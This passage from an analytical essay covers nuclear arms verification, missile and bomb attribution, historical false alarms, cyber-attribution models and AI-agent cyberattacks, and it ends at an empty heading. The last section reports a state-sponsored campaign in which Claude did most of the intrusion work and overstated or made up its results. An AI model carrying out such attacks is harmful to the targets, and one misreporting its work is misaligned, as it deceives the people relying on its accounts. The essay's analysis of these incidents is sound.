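In such an increase, weapons could reach the bombers in days or weeks, but each submarine would have to return to port for loading, and loading the whole fleet would take many months. An observer might notice unusual traffic around storage sites and docks without learning how many warheads had moved.

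### Inspections by satellite

Morić and Korda propose to narrow this gap with "cooperative technical means". The United States and Russia would keep New START's limits, resume exchanging data, refrain from interfering with each other's satellites, and show their weapons to those satellites on request. They could open silo doors as a satellite passed overhead to show whether a missile was inside. They could paint codes on mobile launchers and bombers so that analysts did not count the same one twice.

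Warheads could be counted in two ways. One is to extend the bomber rule by assigning a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, which is simple but would bring back START's counting errors. The other is to uncover a missile's re-entry vehicles while a satellite photographs them. Analysts could not tell real warheads from decoys in the photograph, but the number of objects visible would be an upper limit on the number of warheads the missile carried.

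That limit would hold only for the missile on display and only at that moment. The crew could add warheads after the satellite had passed, and a scheduled pass gives the hosts more time to prepare than a short-notice inspection does. Morić and Korda accept that the scheme would leave some uncertainty but argue that it would still make cheating harder. Their main precedent is SALT II, which both countries observed for years without inspectors. But SALT II set no overall limit on warheads, so it is a better precedent for the part of the proposal that covers launchers. The scheme's main advantage is political, because Russia opposes intrusive inspections but might accept satellites.

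### The Shenzhen summit

On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping held their countries' first three-way summit in Shenzhen, China. They agreed to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) found no steps towards limits in their joint statement. It also reported that Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia first make deep cuts. This may mean that China is slightly more open to limits, or Xi may simply have left the condition out.

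The next day Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, said there were no grounds to expect formal arms control talks, with Washington alone or among the three, but that the summit might bring a detailed discussion closer (Kommersant, *Рябков*, 2026). Abdalla reported that Trump had cast doubt on whether the United States would reduce its arsenal (*Trump invokes Yalta talks as he outlines vision*, 2026).

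China has less reason than the United States or Russia to accept limits. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) reports that China has more than 600 warheads, while the other two have more than 5,000 each. Disclosure would also harm China more. New START required the United States and Russia to give each other the coordinates of their bases, which both could accept because they had very large forces and many submarines at sea. As Waltz argued, a smaller force depends more on an attacker's doubt about where its weapons are.

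### How exact the count has to be

People who regret the end of New START expect military planners to assume the worst. Michael Elliott, who represented the US Joint Chiefs of Staff in the negotiations, told the Council on Foreign Relations that intelligence estimates will change from narrow figures to ranges, and that commanders will then "probably ask for more stuff". The missile gap is a precedent. The treaty's ban on interfering with national technical means has also lapsed, so if a warning satellite fails or goes blind, analysts have one less reason to rule out an attack.

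Others doubt that the loss matters much for deterrence. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022) records critics who argued in 2010 that Russia would probably cut its forces even without the treaty and that the two countries no longer needed such treaties to manage their relations. Morić and Korda want limits, but they write that neither country has a military need for more weapons because both have retaliatory forces that would survive an attack. Trump put the minimum far lower before the Shenzhen meeting, saying "you only need about ten".

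If Russia could not tell whether the United States had 1,500 deployed warheads or 3,000, the uncertainty should not change its decision about whether to strike first. A first strike that destroyed 95 per cent of the warheads would leave 75 or 150, and even 75 could destroy Russia's main cities. Remote monitoring is easily accurate enough to inform that decision.

It is less adequate for planners who want to destroy the other side's weapons before they can be fired, because these planners need one or two warheads for every target. Austin Long, a former Pentagon official, favours a modest increase in American warheads because China's growing force adds targets. Planners who are unsure how many weapons the enemy has also tend to ask for more of their own. Jane Vaynman, a former State Department adviser, objects that Russia and China would respond with their own increases, leaving the United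 States with the same problem. Bundy and Waltz would have rejected the requirement to target the other side's weapons. If they are right, worst-case planning is more a political danger than a military necessity, but it can still produce an arms race, as it did after 1957.

A treaty limit needs a far more accurate count than deterrence, which had worked for decades on rough ones. An observer who can measure a force of about 1,550 warheads only to within 10 per cent cannot distinguish full compliance from a breach of 150. A breach that size would hardly affect deterrence, and by the traditional American standard a treaty is verifiable enough if the United States can detect militarily significant cheating in time to respond. But smaller doubts can still destroy political support for a treaty. In 2023 members of the House Armed Services Committee called the extension of New START "naive" and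 argued that agreements nobody can enforce only undermine American security. To answer them, a government has to show that the other side is keeping to the number it signed, which requires someone to look under the nose cones of its missiles.

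## Tracing a nuclear attack to its source

Satellites and inspectors can establish how many missiles a rival has, but the victim of a nuclear attack also has to know who launched it. The victim would probably know the source of a missile launched from land before it hit. A missile launched from a submarine would be harder to trace, and tracing a smuggled bomb could take months.

### From the exhaust plume to the launch site

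A ballistic missile's engines burn only for the first few minutes of flight. The hot water vapour and carbon dioxide in the exhaust emit strong infrared light, which satellites can detect from tens of thousands of kilometres away. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes the American Defense Support Program satellites, each of which has a strip of about 6,000 infrared detectors that scans the earth's face every ten seconds. These satellites reportedly detected every Scud missile that Iraq fired in the 1991 Gulf War. Their successors can also identify the type of missile, according to CSIS's *Space-based Infrared System (SBIRS)*.

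Once the engines stop, a warhead coasts under gravity like a thrown stone, so its speed and direction at that moment largely determine where it will land. Let v be its speed, γ its angle of climb, r its distance from the earth's centre and GM the strength of the earth's gravity. The warhead then travels through an angle φ around the earth, where

tan(φ/2) = Q sin γ cos γ / (1 − Q cos² γ), and Q = v²r / GM

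A warhead released at a height of 200 kilometres, moving at 7 kilometres a second and climbing at 25 degrees, travels about 9,500 kilometres, far enough to reach the United States from Russia. If the measured speed is 1 per cent too low, the warhead will land nearly 400 kilometres beyond the predicted point. Locating the launch site does not require this calculation, because the satellite detects the missile while it is still close to its launcher. The victim would therefore know more precisely where the missile came from than where it was going. Ground radars improve the forecast once the warheads rise above the horizon, and can track each one if a missile releases several.

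A missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast takes about half that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). Analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information and decide. Moscow has sometimes had even less time. In 1983 Soviet radars could give up to 15 minutes' warning, and new satellites were meant to extend this to perhaps 30. By 2000 several of Russia's satellites had failed, and Russia had lost a radar station in Latvia. Forden and colleagues calculated that a Trident, an American submarine missile, fired from the Atlantic at that time could destroy Moscow less than ten minutes after radar first detected it. One fired from the Pacific could arrive with no warning at all.

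### Targets that cannot move

If a missile rises from a known silo field, its owner is obvious. The victim also knows where to strike back, because silos and air bases do not move, and the United States and Russia gave each other the coordinates of theirs under New START. Some of those silos would be empty after an attack, but the attacker's cities would remain as targets.

A secure second-strike force gives a government time to find out who attacked it, or whether anyone did, because retaliation against cities does not have to be fast. American submarines at sea would probably survive a first strike, so a president could wait for the explosions, and for better evidence, before replying. Only a government that wants to fire its own missiles before the enemy's arrive must identify the attacker within minutes. The American system allows for such an early launch. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear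 command, said that land-based missiles would fire two minutes after an order and that nobody could then reverse it.

### Four attacks that never happened

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian warning command in Colorado, showed a mass Soviet attack that included more than 200 submarine missiles. A test scenario had got into the live computer system. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, described what followed in a memorandum attached to Odom (1979), *NORAD False Alarm*. Within a minute, officers at other command posts noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. An emergency conference dismissed the threat in under six minutes. Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that in the meantime at least ten fighters had taken off, along with the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard.

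Brown assured President Carter that the same mistake could not happen again, because nobody could now connect the test computer without warning everyone concerned. Seven months later a faulty computer chip caused another alarm. The displays showed two missiles, then none, then 200, and officers again found no missiles in the raw data.

The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 began with the sensor. Soviet satellites watched the American missile fields at a low angle, past the edge of the earth, so that a rising missile would stand out against black space. The long path through the atmosphere also absorbed most of the sunlight reflected from clouds. That night the sun, the satellite and a missile base in Montana lined up, and high clouds probably reflected sunlight into the sensor. The system reported one launch and then four more.

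Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, decided that nobody would start a war with five missiles. He also distrusted the new satellites, and ground radar showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*. Forden points out that Petrov's reasoning would not have helped if the glint had looked like hundreds of launches. The Soviet Union later added a satellite over the Atlantic, apparently to watch the same fields from a second angle.

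On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from an island off Norway to study the northern lights. They had arranged for neighbouring countries to receive notice in December, but the message never reached the Russian radar crews, the Atomic Heritage Foundation reports. On radar, the rocket's height, speed and discarded parts resembled those of a Trident missile. It was heading away from Russia, but its path crossed the route that American land-based missiles would take to Moscow. A nuclear explosion on that route could blind the radars before a larger attack. Russia's satellites showed that no missiles had left the American silos, and the alert ended after roughly ten minutes.

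Accounts differ on how dangerous this was. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Pavel Podvig, who studies Russia's nuclear forces, told Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) that the alarm probably never reached Yeltsin and the briefcase scene may have been staged afterwards. He rated the danger at three out of ten, because Russia's standard procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on its own soil. If he is right, the radar operators' suspicion of the wrong country did not bring Russia close to a nuclear launch.

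### How much to believe an alarm

Checks against other sensor data helped to end all four alarms, and a short calculation shows why such checks matter so much. Suppose the chance of a real attack on an ordinary day is one in a million. The satellites would detect 99 per cent of real attacks, but they also give a false alarm on one day in a thousand. The chance that a given alarm is real is then

(0.000001 × 0.99) / (0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001)

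which is about one in a thousand. If radars with the same error rates also report an attack, and their mistakes have nothing to do with those of the satellites, the chance rises to about one in two.

Politics can change the estimated chance of attack as much as a second sensor can. If leaders already believe that the daily chance of attack is one in a thousand, a satellite alarm alone raises it to one in two. Petrov's alarm came in an autumn when Soviet leaders worried that a coming NATO exercise might be cover for an invasion. The calculation also fails if both sets of data pass through one faulty computer, which is why the officers in 1979 and 1980 had to check the raw readings.

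Critics of prompt launch think the United States should give up the option, since a president who could not fire at once would have to wait for clearer information. Defenders reply that a president can already choose to wait, would be unlikely to read an ambiguous signal as an all-out attack, and deters enemies better with both choices available. The false alarms give some support to each side. People did wait, but in 1983 they did so partly because the false warning happened to show only five missiles.

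### A launch from shared waters

A missile fired from a submarine can be traced to a patch of ocean, but that may not identify the country that fired it. American, British, French and Russian submarines all use the North Atlantic. Knowing the type of missile would narrow the list, but Britain and the United States both use the Trident. A radar that measures only height and speed, like the Russian ones in 1995, might not even distinguish a missile from a research rocket.

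There may be very little time to investigate before impact. On 3 October 1979, a radar in Oregon misidentified an object falling from space as a missile launched from a submarine off the coast. William Odom, a White House military aide, took the call and later wondered "how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call*.

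After an explosion, the victim would have more evidence. It would know where its own submarines had been, friendly governments could account for theirs, and there might be recordings from underwater microphones. Brodie's point about hostility would also apply, since few countries would have a motive. No state has carried out such an attack, so nobody knows how well this evidence would identify the attacker.

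Suppose it left four equally likely suspects, so that q, the chance of identifying the attacker, is 25 per cent. If the weapon certainly works, the threatened harm is 1,000 and the gain is 20, the attack is worthwhile only if r, the chance of retaliation, is below 8 per cent. Deterrence would then seem to need only a small r, but r could fall along with q, because a government that is 75 per cent likely to be wrong about its target may well refuse to retaliate. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (2020) shows with a formal model that detecting more attacks of this ambiguous kind can even weaken deterrence.

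### What the debris of a bomb can reveal

A bomb that arrives by lorry or cargo ship has no trajectory to follow. Investigators would have to rely on intelligence, police work and nuclear forensics, the analysis of nuclear material to find out where it came from and how it was made. The material may be an intercepted sample or debris from an explosion. *Nuclear Forensics*, by the American Physical Society and AAAS, gives approximate times for each step after an explosion.

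| What investigators want to know | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Whether the explosion was nuclear | An hour or less |
| Whether the bomb used uranium or plutonium | Hours to days |
| The mix of isotopes in the fuel | Several days after samples reach a laboratory |
| The fuel's age, production and history | A week to months |
| The design of the bomb | Weeks to months |

Isotopes are forms of an element that differ in weight, and their proportions record how someone produced the fuel. In a reactor, plutonium-240 builds up alongside plutonium-239 the longer the fuel stays in, so the ratio between them indicates how the operators ran the reactor. Another pair shows the plutonium's age. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years, and chemists remove the americium when they purify the metal. After t years, the ratio of americium to the remaining plutonium-241 is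 therefore about

2^(t/14.3) − 1

A ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 of 0.62 means the plutonium was purified about ten years ago. An explosion changes the mix of isotopes, so analysts working from debris must first correct for what the blast created and destroyed.

These measurements might show that the plutonium spent a short time in a reactor and left a reprocessing plant a decade ago. To identify the country it came from, analysts need to compare the results with samples from the possible sources. Their task was easier in 1949, when the debris over the Pacific could have come from only one country and the main question was what kind of bomb it was. Many of the samples and records analysts need now are held abroad, often by governments with reasons to keep them secret. Even an incomplete collection can help analysts rule out some of the possible sources.

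Even a perfect match would identify only the source of the material. The owner might have supplied it, lost it or never known it was missing.

The American Physical Society and AAAS warned that the United States had too few specialists, many of them near retirement. In an earlier report, the National Academies found that the analysis took longer than desired even in exercises where the laboratories had advance notice and fairly good data. The National Academies' *Restoring and Improving Nuclear Forensics to Support Attribution and Deterrence* (2021) reported that the work had become faster and scientists were still adding to the databases, but that the field had suffered recent organisational setbacks.

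Political leaders may act before investigators have traced a nuclear attack to its source. Participants in a 2009 American intelligence workshop were confident that investigators would eventually identify those who had carried out and sponsored an attack, but "far less confident" that they could do so quickly. *Nuclear Attribution and Hot Cognition* (Aftergood, 2014) quotes the workshop's warning that officials under pressure might fix on "the usual suspects" and fill gaps in the evidence with emotion. An innocent state with a bad reputation might therefore suffer before the guilty one was identified.

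### Could a state hide behind terrorists?

A government might try to avoid retaliation by secretly giving a bomb to a terrorist group. American officials used this possibility to help justify the invasion of Iraq in 2003. *The Sham of All Fears* (Lieber and Press, 2013) argues that no sensible leader would give terrorists a bomb. A leader who did not mind retaliation could attack directly, so using terrorists makes sense only if the sponsor has a good chance of staying anonymous.

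With no nuclear attacks by terrorists to study, researchers used a database of more than 18,000 conventional terrorist attacks from 1998 to 2008, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Who's Afraid of Nuclear Terrorism*. Investigators identified the group responsible for 40 per cent of attacks that killed four people or fewer, but 73 per cent of those that killed more than 100. For attacks that killed at least ten people in the United States or the territory of a major ally, they identified the group in 36 of 37 cases, or 97 per cent.

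The next step is to trace the group to its sponsor. Most terrorist groups had only one or two state sponsors, and in 2013 Pakistan was the only sponsor of terrorism that had nuclear weapons or enough material to make one. A government would also want to give its bomb to a capable group it had trusted for years, and investigators would probably know about that relationship. Lieber and Press add in *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* (International Security) that most identifications come from intercepted calls, informants, routine detective work and tips from allies. They think officials who complain in public about weak nuclear forensics encourage enemies to believe an anonymous attack could work.

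Thirty-seven cases is a small sample, so at the usual 95 per cent confidence level the true attribution rate could be anywhere from about 86 to 99.9 per cent. This hardly matters to the argument, since even a 14 per cent chance of escaping identification makes an attack far too risky for a government that expects to be destroyed if it is identified.

Whether conventional attacks are a good guide to nuclear ones is less clear. Leah (2013), in *Article Review 25*, was largely persuaded that a nuclear attack would be easier to trace, because ordinary weapons have many more possible suppliers. Lieber and Press also expect a nuclear attack to set off an unprecedented search. But terrorist groups often claim conventional attacks, while a group protecting a nuclear sponsor would have strong reason to keep quiet. One reader asked how many of the identifications depended on such claims. Press had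 already noted that the United States firmly attributed the attacks of 11 September 2001 to al-Qaeda well before the group claimed them, but that is only one case. The percentages also measure how often investigators identified the group, not how often they identified a state behind it. For that step, Lieber and Press rely on the short list of sponsors.

Another reader suggested that a sponsor could blame a rogue part of its own security services. Press replied that an adviser who proposed relying on the victim's mercy in this way would probably be hanged. His reply works for a deliberate plot but doesn't cover a real theft. In *New Study Downplays Threat of “Nuclear Handoff,” But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013), the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation accepts that a deliberate transfer is very unlikely and worries more about terrorists stealing uranium and building a crude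 bomb. Leah raises the possibility of an individual supplier like A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist who sold nuclear technology abroad. The threat of retaliation against a state may not frighten thieves or individual suppliers, but the prospect of blame gives governments a reason to guard their material better.

### Blinded satellites and invented data

In 1979 and 1995, working satellites helped officers dismiss alarms by showing that no missiles had left their silos. A blinded satellite cannot show this. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that New START's protection for satellites has lapsed just as the United States and Russia are moving their nuclear command systems to digital technology.

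Artificial intelligence could also falsify the data from a working satellite. Rehman, writing for the Modern War Institute, argues that advanced AI could insert fake images into a satellite feed, mislead automated detection systems, or imitate people in a country's nuclear chain of command. Underwater drones could copy the signature of a missile submarine, which would help protect real submarines but might also make a launch at sea harder to trace. Rehman quotes the analyst Edward Geist, who thinks a world dominated by deception would not fit the usual Western idea of strategic stability, but that its consequences are far from obvious. Uncertainty might lead states to build more weapons and spy more aggressively, but it might also discourage a first strike, because an attacker could not trust its information about the enemy's forces.

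This is a forecast, and Rehman gives no example of AI deceiving a nuclear warning system. To fake an attack through the sensors, an intruder would have to make satellites and radars show the same missiles on consistent paths. It would be easier to corrupt a computer that combines their data, as the 1979 test scenario roughly did by accident. Separate access to the raw readings exposed the error then and would still be a good defence.

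Deception might do more damage after a bomb exploded without warning. Lieber and Press expect investigators to identify the culprit largely through intercepted communications and informants' reports, and AI could forge some of that evidence. The debris would be much harder to forge, because fallout would spread across borders, laboratories in many countries could analyse it, and no software can change its isotopes. A forger could still tamper with the databases used for comparison, but not easily with every country's copy. A government might have to wait weeks for results from the debris, the evidence least open to forgery.

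## Cyberattacks, AI agents and uncertain attribution

A satellite can trace a ballistic missile to its launch site within minutes. A cyberattack is harder to trace because it may pass through computers in several countries, and the attackers can copy another group's tools. William Lynn, then the US deputy defence secretary, said in 2010 that a missile "comes with a return address", whereas a computer virus generally does not. Deterrence by punishment depends on knowing whom to punish. Investigators have still traced some of the largest cyberattacks to governments, but slowly, and some victims did not know for months that anyone had attacked them.

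### Seven months to name Russia

In June 2017, malicious software called NotPetya infected computers in Ukraine and spread abroad. It looked like ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, but the British government concluded that its main purpose was to disrupt. According to the government's statement, published in WiredGov's *Russian military ‘almost certainly’ responsible for destructive 2017 cyber attack* (2018), the attack particularly affected Ukraine's financial, energy and government institutions. Because the software spread indiscriminately, it also hit businesses elsewhere in Europe and in Russia.

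Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) reports that the shipping company Maersk alone lost $300 million and that ports closed worldwide. The security firm ESET estimated that 80 per cent of the damage fell on Ukraine. The consumer goods company Reckitt Benckiser had trouble producing and shipping its goods for up to two months. According to The Washington Times (2018), the White House put the total damage in the billions of dollars.

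Ukraine's security service blamed Russia within days, but other governments had reason to discount an accusation from a country already in conflict with Russia. Britain and the United States named Russia on 15 February 2018, more than seven months after the attack. *Russia Blamed for ‘Costliest Cyberattack in History’* (Meyer, 2018) called this an unusual step for them.

The British accusation rested on two judgements quoted in The Washington Times. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's technical authority on such attacks, assessed that the Russian military was "almost certainly" responsible. The government then considered "the broader context" and judged that the Kremlin was responsible too. Forensic work can link software to a military unit, but it rarely shows who gave the order. Russia categorically denied the charge.

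The White House promised "international consequences". In March 2018 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Russian agencies and individuals over NotPetya and other conduct, including election interference. In October 2020 American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers. No government publicly responded with force or a destructive cyberattack.

In the inequality p × q × r × C > G, q was eventually high, at least for Britain and the United States. The expected punishment was low because the victims were unwilling to do Russia much harm. Better forensics would have led to an earlier accusation but might not have changed the response. A delay of months does not by itself defeat deterrence, since a state can still be punished long after it attacks, but it gives anger time to fade and allies time to lose interest.

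### Why large attacks are easier to trace

In *Tipping the Scales* (2015), the political scientist Jon Lindsay argued that large cyberattacks are easier to attribute than small ones. A large attack takes more preparation, so it leaves more evidence. It also does more harm, so the victim and its allies have reason to assign more investigators and keep them working longer. On this view, deterrence should work best against the most harmful attacks and fail mainly against small ones.

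NotPetya fits the argument about attribution because investigators from several countries worked on it and reached the same conclusion. Lieber and Press found the same pattern in terrorism, where investigators identified the group responsible more often after deadlier attacks.

Espionage is harder to deter because it can benefit the thief without causing visible destruction. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018) describes Titan Rain, a series of break-ins in the early 2000s in which hackers took Army helicopter specifications and Air Force flight-planning software from American military networks. Experts suspected the Chinese government but could not rule out Chinese civilians acting alone or another country posing as China, and the United States did not retaliate.

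*Deterring Cyber Coercion* answers worries about anonymity differently. It argues that an attacker trying to force a concession has to let the victim know what it wants, which reveals its interests. The victim can then threaten those interests even if it can't prove who the attacker is. The argument works best for blackmail, since a spy or saboteur need not demand anything. Even a demand may not identify the attacker if several states want the same thing.

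### A defender with several suspects

In *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, Sandeep Baliga, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Alexander Wolitzky model the problem formally, with one defender and several possible attackers. At most one attacker gets an opportunity to strike, and it decides whether to take it. The defender receives a noisy signal, which represents everything it can learn about a possible attack, such as which systems were hit, where the servers were and the style of the code. It then decides whether to retaliate, and against whom.

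The defender can make three kinds of mistake: perceiving an attack that never happened (a false alarm), missing a real attack (a detection failure), or blaming the wrong attacker (misidentification). In a false alarm in 2018, the Democratic National Committee told the FBI about an apparent Russian attempt to break into its voter database, but the intruders were hackers the party's Michigan branch had hired to imitate Russians.

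A misidentified cyberattack nearly caused real harm in 1998. The US Defense Department found that someone was taking sensitive data from military networks through computers in Abu Dhabi. The United States was then preparing for possible military action against Iraq, and investigators at first blamed Iraq. The United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi before learning that the hackers were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. Brodie had expected a victim to recognise its attacker by obvious hostility between them, but in this case the hostility between the United States and Iraq pointed investigators to the wrong country.

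In the model, an attacker compares its gain with the harm it would suffer from retaliation. If the gain is worth 30 per cent of that harm, it will attack as long as doing so raises its chance of suffering retaliation by less than 30 percentage points. Only the increase matters, because an attacker cannot control how often the defender wrongly blames it for what others do. Mistaken retaliation therefore punishes a state without giving it a reason to hold back.

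The defender wants to punish only the guilty. Suppose that hitting the right attacker is worth y to it, where y is between 0 and 1, and that hitting an innocent one costs it 1, leaving y − 1. If the defender thinks a suspect is guilty with probability β, retaliating against that suspect is worth

β × y + (1 − β) × (y − 1) = y − (1 − β)

on average. It should retaliate only if β is greater than 1 − y. With y at 0.4, the defender must be more than 60 per cent sure.

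If false alarms are left aside, the probability that suspect 1 is guilty is

β₁ = a₁e₁ / (a₁e₁ + a₂e₂ + …)

Here a is how often each suspect attacks, and e is the chance that an attack by that suspect would leave the evidence the defender found. Forensic experts can estimate e, but the answer also depends on a, which is a judgement about how the suspects behave.

### How one attacker shelters another

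Suppose there are two possible attackers, A and B, and A is three times as likely to attack as B. When A attacks, the evidence points to A 80 per cent of the time and to B the other 20 per cent. When B attacks, the evidence points to B 70 per cent of the time.

Out of 100 attacks, A carries out 75 and B carries out 25. On average, the evidence points to B in 15 of A's attacks and 17.5 of B's. If it points to B, the chance that B did it is therefore 17.5 out of 32.5, or 54 per cent.

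If A becomes five times as likely to attack as B, while the evidence stays as good as before, the same calculation gives only a 41 per cent chance that B did it. A is now the more likely culprit, at 59 per cent, even though the evidence points to B. A defender that retaliates whenever it is more than half sure used to punish B for 70 per cent of its attacks, but now punishes B for none of them, solely because A has become more aggressive.

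Evidence pointing to B is left by 70 per cent of attacks by B and 20 per cent of attacks by A, so it is 3.5 times as likely after an attack by B. If A attacks more than 3.5 times as often as B, A is the more likely attacker even when the evidence points to B.

This shelter gives B a reason to attack more often. That makes A slightly less suspect, so A can also attack with less risk. These increases are limited because suspicion depends on how often the attackers strike relative to each other. If both doubled their attacks, each would look as suspicious as before, or slightly more so, because a false alarm would be a less likely explanation. The model always settles at a single equilibrium.

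Some attackers have deliberately tried to create this kind of shelter. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea through North Korean internet addresses. North Korea was easy to blame because it had already attacked Sony Pictures. Russian hackers have also used Iranian tools in the Middle East. When the model allows such imitation, attackers tend to mimic rivals that are aggressive or whose attacks are easy to recognise.

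A government that concentrates on deterring one or two main rivals may therefore encourage everyone else to attack. As others attack more, suspicion of the main rivals also falls. Baliga told Kellogg Insight that a country that wanted to start a war between the United States and China would have every reason to make its hacking look Chinese.

This problem hardly arises with a nuclear missile launched from land. The National Interest's *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, an article based on the model, describes the chance of nuclear retaliation against the wrong adversary as vanishingly small. A missile launched from a submarine in shared waters would be more like a cyberattack, but there would still be far fewer suspects.

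The model assumes that a defender who knew the culprit would want to retaliate, which leaves out one of the difficulties that NotPetya exposed. If governments are reluctant to retaliate even when they are sure who attacked them, deterrence is weaker than the model implies, and better attribution will do less to strengthen it.

### When better detection weakens deterrence

Detecting more attacks does not always deter more of them. Suppose, as before, that A is three times as likely to attack as B, and that the defender's sensors at first miss the 20 per cent of A's attacks that resemble B's. Any evidence that points to B must then come from an attack by B, so the defender can retaliate with confidence, and B faces punishment for 70 per cent of its attacks.

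New sensors then detect the attacks by A that the old ones missed, but cannot tell them apart from B's. When the evidence points to B, the chance that B is guilty is now only 54 per cent. If the defender requires 75 per cent certainty, it stops punishing B. It can't punish A for the newly detected attacks either, since the chance that A was responsible for one is only 46 per cent, so deterrence weakens even though the defender detects more attacks.

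The National Interest concludes that it can be better not to detect an attack if nobody could confidently attribute it. This applies only to deterrence. A victim that detects an attack can also repair the damage and close the gap that let the intruder in, which may matter more than any threat of retaliation.

More certainty can also weaken deterrence. Suppose that every attack by a rival leaves a faint trace, that harmless faults sometimes leave the same trace, and that 60 out of 100 traces come from real attacks. A defender that retaliates whenever it is more than half sure of an attack will retaliate after every trace. A new tool then produces firm proof in half of the real attacks. Of the 70 traces without proof, 30 come from attacks and 40 from faults, so such a trace has only a 43 per cent chance of being an attack. The defender stops retaliating without proof, and the rival's chance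 of punishment falls from 100 per cent to 50. The rival would then attack more often, which would make faint traces more convincing again, so the loss of deterrence might be smaller in the end.

Other improvements reliably strengthen deterrence in the model, including reducing false alarms and detecting more attacks without making the typical attack harder to attribute. A defender also does better if it can commit in advance to retaliate even when it would later prefer not to. The best commitment may call for less retaliation after very ambiguous attacks than the defender would otherwise choose, and for more pressure on the adversaries that are easiest to deter, who may not be the most aggressive ones.

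In the model, a defender always benefits from acquiring a weapon more destructive than any it already has. But a milder new weapon can weaken deterrence, presumably because the defender will be tempted to retaliate with it instead of a harsher one. In the inequality, this would lower C, the harm that the attacker expects.

All this assumes that attackers know what the defender can do to them. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) drops that assumption. In its model, the defender can advertise its ability to retaliate but cannot prove it. This is realistic because many cyber tools stop working once the target has seen them. In some equilibria the advertising deters attacks, but in another the defender benefits by using its signals to lure the attacker into attacking more. An attacker may therefore be unsure both whether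 the defender can retaliate as advertised and whether the defender will identify who attacked.

### Attacks by AI agents

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task in many steps with little human help. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a spying operation in which such agents did most of the work. Anthropic, an American AI company, detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Anthropic's own model, Claude, against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases.

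Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude overstated its results and sometimes made them up, so the operators had to check them. Anthropic investigated for ten days, banned the accounts it found, and informed the authorities and the affected organisations.

Anthropic published its findings in November, about two months after detecting the campaign. That was much faster than the British and American statements on NotPetya, partly because the attackers had sent their instructions through Anthropic's own computers. But Anthropic did not publish its evidence linking the accounts to the Chinese state, so outsiders could not check that link, which is the part of attribution that matters most for deterrence.

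A year later, governments warned about AI agents but did not name a culprit. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported that the NCSC issued its warning on 24 November 2026, after seeing a marked rise in AI-driven attacks since September. The agency said that the agents exploited familiar weaknesses and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of the attacks it had seen. The speed, scale, persistence and cost of the attacks had changed.

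On 5 December the FBI warned in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted several critical infrastructure sectors around the world, including government and law enforcement, since at least October. It described a broader shift towards "largely automated cyberattacks". Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) notes that the bureau did not identify those responsible or announce any arrests or charges.

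The FBI listed internet addresses that attackers had used, but cautioned that an address can later pass to a harmless user. It advised organisations to treat the list as a record of past activity and check it against other evidence. Old addresses do not change at a known rate, so investigators cannot use those changes to date an attack, as they could use radioactive decay in the debris from the 1949 Soviet nuclear test.

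Many of these attackers share the same software. JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprints an earlier alert, from November, which says "a variety of" actors had used one openly published tool since at least August. In one campaign against South Korean financial institutions, attackers took personal information on about 67,000 people. The developer withdrew the tool in October, but copies continued to spread. Both criminals and state-sponsored groups used it, according to the FBI, so finding it on a victim's computer does little to identify who put it there.

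AI also makes an attacker's skill, which investigators have long used as a clue, weaker evidence of who was responsible. The British government noted that NotPetya had required a high level of planning, research and technical capability, which helped to rule out ordinary criminals. According to CyberScoop, a threat report Anthropic published in September 2026 found that AI had removed the skill advantage that once set state hackers apart from lone criminals. Its cases included a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations and a group of Chinese undergraduates producing tools for break-ins.

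This is a problem for Lindsay's argument. If a few people with AI agents can do what once took a large team, more people will be capable of a major attack. The attack may also involve fewer people who could talk, make a careless phone call or turn informant, and Lieber and Press found that most identifications of terrorists come from sources like these. The other half of the argument still holds, since a large attack will draw many investigators. They may also use AI agents, as Anthropic did when it used Claude to analyse the evidence from the 2025 campaign.

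### What the provider of a model can see

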